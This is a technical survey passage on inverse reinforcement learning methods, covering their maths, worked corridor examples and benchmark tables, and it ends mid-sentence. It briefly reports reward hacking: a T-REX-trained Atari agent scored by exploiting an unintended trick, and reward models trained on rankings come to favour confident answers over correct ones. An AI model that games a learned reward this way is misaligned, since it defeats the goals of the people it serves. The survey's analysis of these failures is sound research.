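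The prior is defined over rewards, but the sampler moves among Q-values, so a correction factor is needed. In a problem with one state and one action, $R=(1-\gamma)Q$, so at a discount factor of 0.9, an interval of Q-values of width 1 corresponds to an interval of rewards of width 0.1. In general, the correction factor is the determinant of a matrix with one row per state-action pair. On the large grid, that matrix has 65,536 rows, and computing its determinant with a general method would take hundreds of trillions of operations, far more than planning. Bajgar and colleagues recomputed the determinant only when the best policy changed, and found that omitting it made no significant difference to the samples in practice.

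Ten thousand reward calculations on that grid would take about nine seconds, compared with nearly three hours for the same number of rounds of planning from scratch. The real saving is smaller because Hamiltonian Monte Carlo needs many calculations for each sample. Bajgar and colleagues report that ValueWalk scales better than PolicyWalk on finite problems. On continuous problems, it was better at capturing uncertainty about the reward and at imitation than AVRIL, an earlier method that restricts the posterior to a chosen family of distributions. But when only recorded trajectories are available, ValueWalk may have to use the one next state that was recorded instead of an average over all possible next states, which Bajgar and colleagues describe as a crude approximation.

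### One policy step, one reward step

Zeng and colleagues kept an explicit reward and shortened the inner loop to one step. They choose the reward parameters $\theta$ that make the demonstrator's actions most probable under the soft-optimal policy for that reward, and prove that with a linear reward this is equivalent to maximum-entropy IRL. Each round of their algorithm has three steps:

1. Compute the soft Q-values of the current policy under the current reward, and choose a new policy with probabilities proportional to $e^{Q}$.
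2. Take one path from the demonstrations and one from the new policy.
3. Move $\theta$ to raise the reward of the demonstrator's path relative to the learner's.

GAIL and AIRL had already alternated in this way, but without a proof that the alternation converges. The difficulty is that the new policy is not yet optimal for the current reward, so the gradient in step 3 is biased. Let $e_k$ be the largest error in the Q-values at round $k$. Zeng and colleagues show that

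$$e_k\le\gamma e_{k-1}+2L\,\|\theta_k-\theta_{k-1}\|,$$

where $L$ limits how fast the optimal soft Q-values change with the reward. The policy step shrinks the old error and the reward step adds a new one. If the reward moves by the same small amount each round, the error settles at no more than $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the amount added, which is 100 times at a discount factor of 0.99. Small reward steps therefore keep the policy close enough to optimal for the gradient to be useful.

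With a suitable step size, the average squared gradient after $K$ rounds is on the order of $1/\sqrt K$, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. When the gradient is small, small changes in $\theta$ barely improve the fit. With a linear reward, such a point is the best fit, but with a neural network it may be only a local one. The proof also assumes that step 1 computes the policy's Q-values exactly. This is easier than planning because the policy is fixed, but it still requires carrying values back from distant states. The practical version replaces this step with a few updates of soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning method.

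Zeng and colleagues tested their method on five simulated bodies, with one demonstration for each. The method has two versions, one with a state-only reward and one with a state-action reward. One of the two scored highest on each body, though its lead over f-IRL was under 3 per cent on four of them. They then repeated the test in which a four-legged "ant" loses the use of two legs. In one setup, the learner imitated the healthy ant's demonstrations in the disabled body. In the other, it learned a reward from the healthy ant and used it to train a new policy in the disabled body.

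| Method | Old demonstrations, new body | Old reward, new body |
|---|---|---|
| IQ-Learn | −11.8 | −1.0 |
| AIRL | −5.4 | 130.3 |
| f-IRL | 188.9 | 156.5 |
| Single-loop maximum likelihood | 221.5 | 187.7 |
| True reward | 320.2 | 320.2 |

Training on the transferred reward achieved 59 per cent of the return from training on the true reward. IQ-Learn's score is consistent with the objection to its Q-values, but the comparison also favoured its rivals. The single-loop method used a state-only reward, the only kind f-IRL can learn, and such rewards suit a task where the demonstrator's body changes but its goal stays the same.

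### A guarantee for every step

The result of Zeng and colleagues concerns the average over many rounds, so an individual reward step can still make the fit worse. Chen, Zou and colleagues designed trust region reward optimisation to rule this out. Borrowing an idea from reinforcement learning, their framework replaces a function that is hard to compute with a simpler one that never exceeds it and equals it at the current point. Any step from that point that raises the simpler function must also raise the original.

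Let $\ell(\theta)$ be the average log-probability of the demonstrated actions. The simpler function keeps the old policy fixed while the reward changes, and subtracts a penalty:

$$\ell(\theta_{\text{new}})\ \ge\ J(\pi_E,r_{\text{new}})-J(\pi_{\text{old}},r_{\text{new}})-C\,\epsilon.$$

Here $J$ is a policy's total reward plus its entropy (the demonstrator's entropy is a constant), $\epsilon$ is the largest change in the reward of any state-action pair, and $C$ depends on the number of actions, the size of the rewards and the discount factor. If the algorithm computes the optimal policy exactly in each round and then maximises the right-hand side, the fit never gets worse.

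The theorem is correct, but an algorithm that followed it literally would never learn anything. If no reward changes by more than $\epsilon$, the difference between the two totals can grow by at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is $200\epsilon$ at a discount factor of 0.99. With four actions and rewards of at most 1, $C$ is about 2.7 billion, and the penalty outweighs any possible gain. The same holds for every discount factor and number of actions, so the bound is always highest when the reward stays as it is. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that $C$ is often too large and that the search may need to go wider when the bound peaks at the current reward.

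The practical algorithm, PIRO, uses an adjustable penalty instead, raising it after a large change in the reward and lowering it after a small one. It also trains the policy for several rounds before each set of reward steps. The theorem does not cover this version, but PIRO had the highest score on eight of nine control tasks, usually from one demonstration. On the simulated ant it scored 5,967, compared with 5,383 for single-loop maximum likelihood and 5,926 for the demonstrator. It did less well on harder tasks. In a medium-sized maze, it scored 9.4, compared with 26.9 for the demonstrator.

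A round of PIRO took 96 to 178 seconds, about as long as a round of Zeng and colleagues' method, while a round of GAIL took 3 to 14 seconds. Chen and colleagues argue that PIRO's more stable learning makes up for the slow rounds because it reaches a good reward in fewer of them.

### A reference action with a known reward

The single-loop methods need to try out actions in a simulator or on a robot, but economists usually have only records of what people did. They want the reward itself so they can predict how people would respond to changed conditions. In *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2026) follow econometric practice by fixing the unknown offsets with a reference action, whose reward the observer must know in every state.

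One known reward per state is exactly enough. If $a_0$ is the reference action, combining the soft Bellman equation with $\log\pi=Q_{\text{soft}}-V_{\text{soft}}$ gives

$$V_{\text{soft}}(s)=R(s,a_0)-\log\pi(a_0\mid s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a_0)\,V_{\text{soft}}(s').$$

The values are the only unknowns on the right-hand side, and there is no maximum, so no planning is necessary. The solution is the value of a policy that always takes $a_0$ and receives $-\log\pi(a_0\mid s)$ on top of the usual reward.

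Suppose the observer knows that going left in the corridor earns 0 in A and B and 1 in C. A soft-optimal demonstrator goes left 32.9 per cent of the time in A, 14.9 per cent in B and 26.3 per cent in C. Going left from A leaves the demonstrator in A, so $V(A)=1.11+0.9V(A)$, which gives $V(A)=11.12$. Then $V(B)=1.90+0.9\times11.12=11.91$ and $V(C)=1+1.33+0.9\times11.91=13.05$. These are the correct soft values, and the inverted equation now gives the correct rewards for going right.

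If the reference reward is wrong, the inferred reward is wrong too, even though it fits the demonstrations just as well. If the observer assumes that going left earns 0 in C too, the inferred reward is 0.9 for going right from B or C and 0 for everything else, which predicts the same behaviour in the corridor. But if someone rewires the buttons so that "right" moves the agent left, a planner with this reward that starts in A or B moves back and forth between them forever and never visits C, the only cell the demonstrator cared about. A reference is sometimes easy to justify, as when a customer can choose to buy nothing, but in driving it is hard to think of an action whose reward is known in every situation.

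### Estimating the reward from records alone

The equation for the reference action still contains the transition probabilities, which are hard to estimate when a state has many variables. Kang and colleagues avoid estimating them. They train a Q-network to minimise the sum of the negative log-probability of the recorded actions and the squared error in the Bellman equation for the reference action.

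The second quantity is hard to estimate because the records show only one next state at a time. Suppose an action leads to states worth 0 or 10 with equal probability. The correct average is 5, but each observed outcome misses it by 5, so even a perfect Q-function appears to have a squared error of 25 (ignoring discounting). Minimizing this error would distort the Q-values. To correct for this, a second network learns to predict the average next value. Its squared error is also 25, and subtracting it leaves the true error of zero. The algorithm, GLADIUS, alternates between updating the two networks. The single-loop methods also alternate between two updates, but both of GLADIUS's are regressions on fixed data, so it never has to run a policy in the environment.

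Kang and colleagues prove that GLADIUS reaches the correct Q-function rather than a local optimum if the networks can represent it and meet certain technical conditions, which sufficiently wide networks satisfy. The error, averaged over the states and actions that the demonstrator visits, falls with the square root of the number of observations and with the fourth root of the number of training steps.

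In a simulated version of Rust's bus problem with 20 mileage levels and 1,000 buses observed for 100 periods each, GLADIUS estimated the reward with an average error of 0.52 per cent. The error for Rust's nested algorithm was 0.71 per cent, even though it had the exact dynamics and the correct form of the cost function. IQ-Learn's error was 113 per cent, worse than guessing zero for every reward.

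GLADIUS did better than Rust's algorithm partly because the test counted errors only in states the buses had visited, and most observations were at low mileages. In a dataset where no bus was kept running at a mileage of 10, Rust's method came closer to the true reward of −10, estimating −10.12 against GLADIUS's −9.36. The main advantage of GLADIUS is in larger problems. When Kang and colleagues added 100 irrelevant variables, which made the number of states about 130 digits long, its error rose only to 11 per cent, while methods that need transition probabilities could not be used. However, all the data came from simulated soft-optimal managers, so these tests did not measure how GLADIUS performs when the demonstrator model is wrong.

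### Comparing policies without recovering the reward

Some questions can be answered without the offsets. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* shows that using $\log\pi$ as the reward gives the correct difference in value between any two policies, as long as the dynamics and discount factor stay the same. This works because $\log\pi$ is the true reward shaped by the potential $-V_{\text{soft}}$.

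In the corridor, always going right from A earns 8.1 under the true reward, and always going left earns nothing. Using the logarithms of the demonstrator's choice probabilities as the reward gives totals of −3.02 and −11.12, which also differ by 8.1. An analyst could therefore estimate, without a reference action, what people would lose if a platform removed one of its options. If the dynamics change, the differences are no longer reliable and the analyst needs a normalisation. The paper generalises the reference action to any known average. For example, the observer may assume that the rewards in each state average zero.

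The paper's main contribution is a way to compute confidence intervals for such estimates. Flexible machine-learning methods usually introduce a bias that makes ordinary intervals invalid, and the paper derives a correction that removes most of it. With enough data, the intervals become accurate if the demonstrator is soft-optimal, the discount factor is correct and every action has at least some minimum probability. They measure only sampling error, so they can narrow around a false estimate if the demonstrator model is wrong, as in the example of the treat and the meal.

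### Loop-Free IRL

These econometric methods assume a short list of actions whose probabilities the observer can estimate one by one, but a robot arm chooses from a continuous range of movements. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with PIRO, handles this case with a diffusion policy, a network trained to remove noise from the demonstrator's actions, as an image generator removes noise from pictures. The network thereby learns in which direction to change an action to make it more typical of the demonstrator. This direction is the gradient of $\log\pi(a\mid s)$ with respect to the action.

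Because $V_{\text{soft}}(s)$ does not depend on the action, this is also the gradient of a soft-optimal demonstrator's Q-function. (The paper also allows for a scale factor and a reference policy.) The method uses this fact in three stages, each of which runs once:

1. **Q-values.** Train a Q-network whose gradient matches the diffusion policy's, and which rates demonstrated actions slightly above small variations on them. Then fit a second network to the soft values.
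2. **Offsets.** Train a network to choose the offset $b(s)$ for each state. It favours offsets that make the implied rewards small, and sets the value of final states, where the task is over, to zero.
3. **Reward.** Compute $Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a)-\gamma V_{\text{soft}}(s')$ for every recorded step and train a reward network to predict it.

The second stage serves the same purpose as the reference action, but its assumption is harder to check. A preference for small rewards can favour the wrong reward. Averaged over the demonstrator's steps in the corridor, the squared reward is 0.73 for the true reward and 0.54 for $\log\pi$, which transfers very badly. On steps taken at random, the figures are 0.33 and 1.15, so the preference favours the true reward. The method uses both demonstrations and data from a reference policy, and the reward it recovers depends on the mixture of the two. Final states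 help in tasks that have them, but the corridor has none.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues compared the method with eight others on three mazes, a simulated kitchen, and two tasks: turning a pen with a robot hand and pushing a T-shaped block. The table gives the hours of training and the correlation between the learned and true rewards on the same state-action pairs.

| Task | Fastest other method | Loop-Free IRL | Speed-up | Correlation |
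|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 1.38 | 0.43 | 3.2 | 0.83 |
| Medium maze | 2.65 | 1.07 | 2.5 | 0.76 |
| Large maze | 3.05 | 1.80 | 1.7 | 0.84 |
| Kitchen | 3.33 | 1.87 | 1.8 | 0.67 |
| Block pushing | 1.57 | 0.62 | 2.5 | 0.72 |
| Pen | 3.79 | 1.71 | 2.2 | 0.79 |

When a diffusion policy was already available, the speed-up was between 2 and 5 times. The gain over the single-loop method of Zeng and colleagues was larger, about tenfold in the kitchen. But these times include only learning the reward. Obtaining a policy that maximises it also requires solving one forward problem, as Chen and colleagues did to test the rewards in the mazes and the kitchen.

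The average correlation was 0.77, compared with 0.69 for the next best method and 0.53 for IQ-Learn. Removing the offsets made the results worse on every task. A correlation of 0.77 is encouraging, but it means the learned reward accounts for only about 60 per cent of the variation in the true one. However, the measure counts harmless shaping as error, so it may understate how useful the rewards are in the original environment.

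### How a habit becomes a reward

All these methods except ValueWalk, which uses the Boltzmann-rational model, depend on the demonstrator being exactly soft-optimal. They therefore treat the demonstrator's habits as preferences, as AIRL does.

Suppose someone wants to reach C and behaves like a soft-optimal demonstrator in A and C, but confuses the directions in B and goes left 70 per cent of the time instead of 15. The observer has unlimited data and knows the correct rewards for going left. Inverting the soft Bellman equation then gives these rewards for going right:

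| Starting cell | True reward | Inferred reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.39 |
| B | 0 | −1.34 |
| C | 1 | 0.86 |

The observer interprets the habit in B as a dislike of going right from there. This also distorts the inferred reward in A, where the person makes no systematic mistake. Because B now seems less valuable, the observer concludes that the person keeps walking towards it because they enjoy the step from A to B. An optimal planner that starts in A with these rewards goes to B, turns back, and repeats this forever without reaching C.

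### Whether an inner loop protects against this

Planning in full for every candidate reward computes what the demonstrator model implies, but when the reward is unrestricted, it does not test whether that model is true. The likelihood is highest when the predicted choice probabilities equal the observed ones, and with the rewards for going left fixed, only the reward in the table achieves that. Rust's nested loop, the single-loop method and direct inversion therefore all have the same solution, and the nested loop takes longest to find it.

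Restricting the reward to depend only on the cell can reveal the mistake. The log-odds of going right must then equal $0.9[V(B)-V(A)]$ in A, $0.9[V(C)-V(B)]$ in C and $0.9[V(C)-V(A)]$ in B, so the log-odds in B must be the sum of those in A and C. For the person with the habit, the log-odds are 0.71 in A and 1.03 in C, which sum to 1.74. The observed log-odds in B are −0.85, so no state-only reward fits. With equally many observations from each cell, maximum likelihood gives almost equal rewards for A and C, and its predictions miss the observed percentage in every cell by 20 points, so an observer who checks the fit will see that the model is wrong.

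This protection comes from the restriction, not from the inner loop. The check only adds two log-odds and compares the result with a third, which takes no planning. It also misses some mistakes. If the person confuses left with right equally often in all three cells, so that every probability is reversed, all three log-odds change sign and the first two still sum to the third. A state-only reward then fits perfectly, with A as the best cell and C as the worst.

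One advantage of inner-loop methods is that the observer can replace the planner. Evans and colleagues inserted a hyperbolic discounter, and Bajgar and colleagues note that Bayesian IRL can use other models of the demonstrator if the observer changes the likelihood. Inversion can accommodate some biases just as easily if the observer knows them. If a person discounts too steeply or misjudges the dynamics, the observer puts that person's discount factor or beliefs into the inverted equation in place of the true ones. But a Naive discounter's choices reveal only how they value things now, while their plans depend on how they expect to value them later, so the observer has to solve a planning problem to connect the two.

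## 2019 to 2026: learning from demonstrators known to be imperfect

An observer who knows a demonstrator's bias can build it into the model, but observers often know only that the demonstrations are not very good. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that seeing more of the same behaviour won't reveal the bias. From 2019, several groups therefore looked for other information that people could realistically supply, such as which demonstrations went better, which demonstrators are more skilled, or how much reward a demonstrator could be losing.

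### Rankings in place of optimality

People can often recognise good performance at a task they can't do well themselves. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, a method that uses such judgements. It takes trajectories ranked from worst to best and learns a reward that explains the ranking, rather than one that makes the demonstrations look optimal.

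Suppose someone wants to be in C. They make three ten-step walks in the corridor, starting from A each time and often turning the wrong way. They then rank the walks.

| Walk | Steps begun in A | Steps begun in B | Steps begun in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Middle | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Best | 3 | 3 | 4 |

On average, the walks include 5.3 steps in A and 2 in C, compared with 4.4 and 2.4 for a random walk. A maximum-entropy observer who doesn't know the ranking therefore infers that the person prefers A to C. But the ranking implies that C is worth more than A, because the best walk differs from the middle one only by having two more steps in C and two fewer in A. A planner that heads straight for C can spend eight steps there, twice as many as in the best walk.

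Three ranked walks do not fully determine the reward, however. A reward of 3 in B, 1 in C and 0 in A gives the walks totals of 6, 11 and 13, which ranks them correctly. But a planner with that reward would alternate between B and C and spend only four steps in C, no more than the person did.

T-REX represents the reward by a neural network. Let $R_\theta(\tau)$ be the total reward the network gives to the states along trajectory $\tau$. Training minimises

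$$\mathcal L(\theta)=-\sum_{\tau_i\prec\tau_j}\log\frac{e^{R_\theta(\tau_j)}}{e^{R_\theta(\tau_i)}+e^{R_\theta(\tau_j)}},$$

where the sum runs over pairs in which $\tau_j$ ranks above $\tau_i$. This is an ordinary classification problem: given two trajectories, predict the better one. It needs no dynamics, no record of the demonstrator's actions and no planning. The forward problem comes up only once, at the end, when reinforcement learning trains a policy on the finished reward.

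For their tests on Atari games, Brown and colleagues recorded a program at 12 stages of its training on each game and ranked the recordings by score. For most games, they cut the recordings into 6,000 pairs of short clips. After fitting the reward, they trained a policy on it for 50 million frames.

The table compares each method's results with its best demonstration. D-REX is a later version that generates its own rankings, and it used different demonstrations. Each learned score is the best of three training runs, so a typical run would score lower.

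| Game | Best ranked demonstration | T-REX | Best unranked demonstration | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | – | – |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 |

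T-REX beat the best demonstration on seven of the eight games, while GAIL beat the average demonstration on only one. But a high score does not always mean the learned reward captured the demonstrator's goal. On Q*bert, the reward predicted the scores of new recordings poorly, and the policy earned its points by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstration had shown. On Pong, the reward favoured long games over winning ones.

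In simulated running and hopping tasks, a half-cheetah and a hopper trained with T-REX travelled further than they did in the demonstrations. An ant trained with T-REX on the better of two sets of demonstrations didn't travel as far as it did in that set.

### When the judge is wrong

T-REX replaces an assumption about the demonstrator with one about the judge. The loss is based on the assumption that the judge chooses between two trajectories according to the Boltzmann-rational model, with a rationality parameter of 1. Under this model, if one trajectory's total reward is 2 higher than another's, the judge prefers it 88 per cent of the time.

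T-REX tolerates a fair amount of random error. On the hopper task, Brown and colleagues swapped neighbouring trajectories in the ranking and found little harm until about 15 per cent of the pairs were in the wrong order. When paid online workers compared the Atari recordings, the majority chose correctly for 63 to 88 per cent of pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator on five of eight games. These tests do not cover consistent mistakes. If someone always prefers the more spectacular of two drives to the safer one, T-REX learns to reward spectacle.

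Reward learning for language models has the same structure. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games by asking people to compare clips during training. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues described InstructGPT, for which they had people rank a model's answers, trained a reward model on the rankings, and then used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model to score well. Developers who use this approach avoid planning for each candidate reward, but they still assume that people's choices are noisily rational. If raters reliably prefer confident answers to correct ones, the reward model learns to give confident answers higher scores.

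### Making rankings out of noise

Ranking takes effort, and many existing recordings have no ranking. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, generate one by making the demonstrator worse on purpose. Their method, D-REX, has four steps:

1. Train a policy to copy the demonstrator's actions.
2. Run the copy with different amounts of noise. For Atari, random actions replace the copy's own actions 2, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the time.
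3. Rank every trajectory with less noise above every trajectory with more.
4. Fit a reward to this ranking with T-REX, and train one policy on it.

D-REX beat the best demonstration on every task except Pong, eight of nine in all. It scored 973 on the half-cheetah task, compared with 188 for the best demonstration. On the hopper task it scored 2,072, compared with 1,168 for the best demonstration, but GAIL scored higher, at 2,700.

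Brown and colleagues also prove a condition under which a learner is sure to beat its demonstrator. Measured by the true reward, the gap between the best policy and the demonstrations must satisfy

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\text{demonstrations})\ >\ \epsilon_\Phi+\frac{2\|\epsilon\|_\infty}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\epsilon_\Phi$ is the largest difference between the learned policy's feature expectations and the best policy's, and $\|\epsilon\|_\infty$ is the largest error in the learned reward. The demonstrator has to be bad enough to leave room for improvement. At a discount factor of 0.99, a reward that is wrong by up to 0.01 in each state requires a gap of more than 2, out of a possible total of 100.

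Brown and colleagues also analyse how quickly comparisons reduce reward ambiguity. If comparisons divided the possible reward weights at random, each would halve the remaining volume on average, and seven would remove 99 per cent of it. They acknowledge that nobody can sample such comparisons in practice. Volume can also overstate the reduction in ambiguity. With 100 features, a region shrunk equally in every direction to 1 per cent of its volume is still 95 per cent as wide as before.

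D-REX gets its extra information from the assumption that the demonstrator is better than random and that adding noise makes performance worse. On the nine tasks, performance fell almost steadily as noise increased. The assumption fails for the person who always takes an immediate treat over a meal, even though the treat is worth 2 and the meal 3.24 by their own considered standards. Choosing at random would earn them 2.62 on average, so adding noise improves their choices. D-REX would rank the noisy choices lower and conclude that the treat is better.

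Even a demonstrator who is much better than random can mislead a method that ranks trajectories by how much noise was added to them. If a skilled driver always follows other cars too closely, noise disrupts this habit along with the driver's skill, so the method treats short gaps as a sign of a good trajectory. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) also objects that performance may not fall steadily with noise in more complex tasks.

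### Watching someone improve

A demonstrator who is still learning provides evidence that a settled one does not, because their behaviour changes. Suppose the person who wants C but goes left from B, towards A, 70 per cent of the time does so only 60 per cent of the time a week later. Their habit still looks like a preference for A, but the change suggests that they want C.

Brown and colleagues used such changes in a simple way, by ranking later trajectories above earlier ones. On most of their control tasks, this worked about as well as ranking by the true reward. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, use the direction of each change as well. They assume that the learner's policy has adjustable parameters $\theta$ and that each update moves them in the direction that raises expected reward fastest:

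$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\alpha_t\,\nabla\mu(\theta_t)\,w.$$

Here $w$ is the reward weights, $\mu$ is the policy's feature expectations, and $\alpha_t$ is the learning rate. The gradient $\nabla\mu$ measures how each feature expectation changes with the parameters. An observer who knows everything except $w$ can solve for $w$ by least squares, without planning.

Suppose a driver takes the riverside road with probability $e^\theta/(1+e^\theta)$, and $\theta$ rises from 0 to 0.5, which raises the probability from 50 to 62 per cent. At $\theta = 0$, the probability increases by 0.25 per unit of $\theta$. The reward weight on the river must then be 0.5/0.25 = 2 if the learning rate is 1, but only 1 if the learning rate is 2, so inferring the scale of the reward requires knowing how fast the driver learns.

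Usually the observer has only trajectories from each stage of learning. The full algorithm, LOGEL, first estimates the policy at each stage by behavioural cloning, then alternates between estimating the learning rates and the weights. Watching more stages reduces the error only up to a point. The remaining error comes from inaccurate gradient estimates, and reducing it requires more trajectories from each stage.

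On a small grid, LOGEL recovered the rewards of four kinds of learner, though only one followed the rule LOGEL assumes. An earlier method by Jacq and colleagues, which assumes that each new policy improves on the last in a particular way, failed on the learner that followed the gradient. LOGEL also found useful rewards for two simulated robots, although training with one of the rewards was slower. T-REX, using rankings by time, succeeded on only one robot. LOGEL had an advantage in this comparison because it was given a few suitable features chosen by hand, while T-REX had to learn its reward with a network.

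All these learners were programs, whereas a person may change for reasons other than getting better at what they want. Someone becoming addicted to smoking also changes steadily in one direction, and LOGEL would treat that change as progress towards a goal. It also learns nothing from a habit that has stopped changing, because there are no updates to learn from.

### Estimating who is skilled

When several people demonstrate the same task, an observer can estimate a separate rationality parameter for each person along with the shared reward, which gives more reliable demonstrators more influence on the result. Beliaev and Pedarsani took this approach in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2025).

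The model estimates skill from how consistent people are and how well they agree with one another. Suppose one driver takes the riverside road on 90 per cent of trips and another takes it on 30 per cent, over the same number of trips. No single preference fits both drivers if their rationality parameters must be positive. The likelihood is highest when the model treats the first driver as skilled and the second as choosing at random, so it infers a preference for the river. If the first driver is in fact following an old habit and the second is choosing carefully, the model has relied on the wrong driver to infer the preference.

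Skill can also vary within one person. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider someone who teaches a robot arm to carry coffee across a table. They concentrate on keeping the cup upright and forget about the laptop nearby. The model gives each feature its own rationality parameter:

$$P(\tau)\propto\exp\Bigl(\sum_i\beta_i\,w_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\Bigr).$$

Only the product $\beta_iw_i$ affects behaviour. A person who doesn't care about the laptop ($w_i=0$) therefore behaves like one who cares but wasn't paying attention ($\beta_i=0$), and an observer can't tell them apart by collecting more demonstrations of the same kind.

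In the method by Merker and colleagues, the robot tells people which features they probably neglected and requests new demonstrations with those features in mind. Features that people attend to should vary little between demonstrations, so the algorithm compares each feature's variance with its variance among simulated demonstrators who either pursue or ignore it. Before the robot makes its request, a language model removes features that most people would consider irrelevant to the task. When the algorithm fits the reward, it gives the features the robot named a high rationality parameter in the new demonstrations and a low one in the old.

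In simulation, this recovered the reward with fewer extra demonstrations than asking about random features did. Merker and colleagues then tested the explanations on 12 people who guided a real robot arm by hand. Rewards learned after an explanation improved by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. They got worse by 0.018 when people received no guidance and by 0.016 when the robot first showed them its current behaviour.

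Most of that difference came from the weighting rather than from better demonstrations. Without the weighting, the demonstrations that followed an explanation also made the reward worse, by 0.017. When the researchers applied the weighting in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer statistically significant. An explanation therefore helps mainly by identifying for the algorithm what the next demonstrations are about. After watching the robot's behaviour, by contrast, participants often misidentified the feature that needed attention.

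The study did not test whether the robot asks the right question, since the explanation always named the neglected feature and the participants knew all four features mattered. In ordinary use, someone who is indifferent to the laptop might keep away from it because the robot mentioned it, and the robot would learn a preference they don't have. Merker and colleagues suggest asking first whether the feature matters. A habit can also hide a neglected feature. If someone always passes the laptop at the same short distance without thinking about it, the variance is low, so the robot would not ask about it.

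### Doing without a rule for choices

Both kinds of skill parameter keep the noisy-rational rule and adjust its strength. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, drop the rule and assume instead that the true reward belongs to a known, limited class. They study questions with many acceptable answers, such as mathematics problems that people can solve and write up in different ways. The learner needs to give only one correct answer, but maximum likelihood fits how often the demonstrator gives each one. It can fail because those frequencies may follow no learnable pattern.

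Their algorithm resembles MWAL, Syed and Schapire's method from 2007, and the number of demonstrations it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate rewards. With 1,000 candidates and an optimal demonstrator, reaching an error of 0.01 takes on the order of 700 demonstrations, ignoring constants. If the true reward is among the candidates, the learner is guaranteed to do nearly as well as the demonstrator, but not to identify the reward or correct the demonstrator's mistakes.

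An observer can also replace a rule with a limit on how much the demonstrator loses. In the example of the treat and the meal, an observer who assumes that the person is optimal concludes that the meal is worth at most 2.47, although its true value is 4. If the observer instead knows only that the person loses at most 1.24 by taking the treat, then $0.81M-2\le1.24$, so the meal is worth at most 4, which allows the true value. This bound holds whether the person was impatient, distracted or misinformed.

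*Sub-optimal Experts Mitigate Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Poiani et al., 2024) combined such demonstrators with an optimal one. If an optimal person waits for the meal, the meal must be worth at least 2.47 but could be worth any amount more. Adding the treat-taker, who is known to lose at most 1.24, limits the meal's value to between 2.47 and 4. An imperfect demonstrator can thus reduce ambiguity about the reward by showing how much reward a mistake can lose.

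### The feasible reward set

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, remove the optimal demonstrator. They describe each demonstrator $k$ by an occupancy measure $d_k$, scaled to add up to 1, and a declared limit $\varepsilon_k$ on the loss. Rewards are non-negative and also add up to 1 over all state-action pairs, so that a loss of 0.1 has a fixed meaning. The loss of a policy with occupancy measure $d$ under reward $r$ is

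$$\text{Loss}(r,d)=\max_{d'}\,r\cdot d'-r\cdot d,$$

where the maximum runs over the occupancy measures of all policies. The feasible reward set contains every reward that respects all the limits:

$$\mathcal R=\{\,r:\ \text{Loss}(r,d_k)\le\varepsilon_k\ \text{ for every demonstrator } k\,\}.$$

The maximum looks like a forward problem for each reward, but linear programming can handle it without a loop. A reward is feasible exactly when some list of values $v$ satisfies

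$$v(s)\ge r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s'),\qquad(1-\gamma)\sum_s\alpha(s)\,v(s)\le r\cdot d_k+\varepsilon_k,$$

for every state, action and demonstrator, where $\alpha(s)$ is the probability of starting in $s$. The first condition makes $v$ at least as high as the optimal values. The second keeps it within $\varepsilon_k$ of what each demonstrator earned. Both are linear in $r$ and $v$, so the program searches over rewards and values at once. Like LPAL, it becomes large on large problems.

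Every new demonstrator adds a constraint, so the set can shrink but never grow. It shrinks exactly when the new demonstrator's loss under some reward still in the set exceeds their declared limit. Kim and colleagues also give a simpler test that is sufficient but not necessary. If earlier demonstrators visited $Z$ state-action pairs and the new one spends a fraction $q$ of their time on other pairs, any limit below $q/Z$ shrinks the set. With 100 pairs visited and 20 per cent of the time spent on new ones, the test requires a limit below 0.002. This threshold is small because the total reward of 1 is spread over many pairs.

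### What the set is guaranteed to recover

Kim and colleagues measure success by the gap, which is the largest loss that the truly optimal policy $d^*$ would have under any reward in the set. If the gap is zero, $d^*$ is optimal under every remaining reward. Both of their guarantees assume that the declared limits are correct.

One guarantee applies when the demonstrators are nearly optimal, alone or in combination:

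$$\text{gap}\ \le\ \min_{(d,\varepsilon)}\bigl\{\|d-d^*\|_1+\varepsilon\bigr\},$$

where $(d,\varepsilon)$ can be any weighted average of the demonstrators and their limits. For a single choice between two options, a demonstrator who picks the better one 95 per cent of the time, with a declared limit of 0.05, gives a bound of 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15.

The other guarantee needs no demonstrator close to optimal, but the demonstrators must expose each wrong reward. Take a reward $\tilde r$ under which the optimal policy would lose more than $\delta$. The theorem requires a reference reward $r'$ that makes the optimal policy optimal, and a demonstrator $k$ whose loss under $r'$ is within $\delta$ of the declared limit. Moving from $r'$ to $\tilde r$ must also increase the optimal policy's lead over that demonstrator. Then

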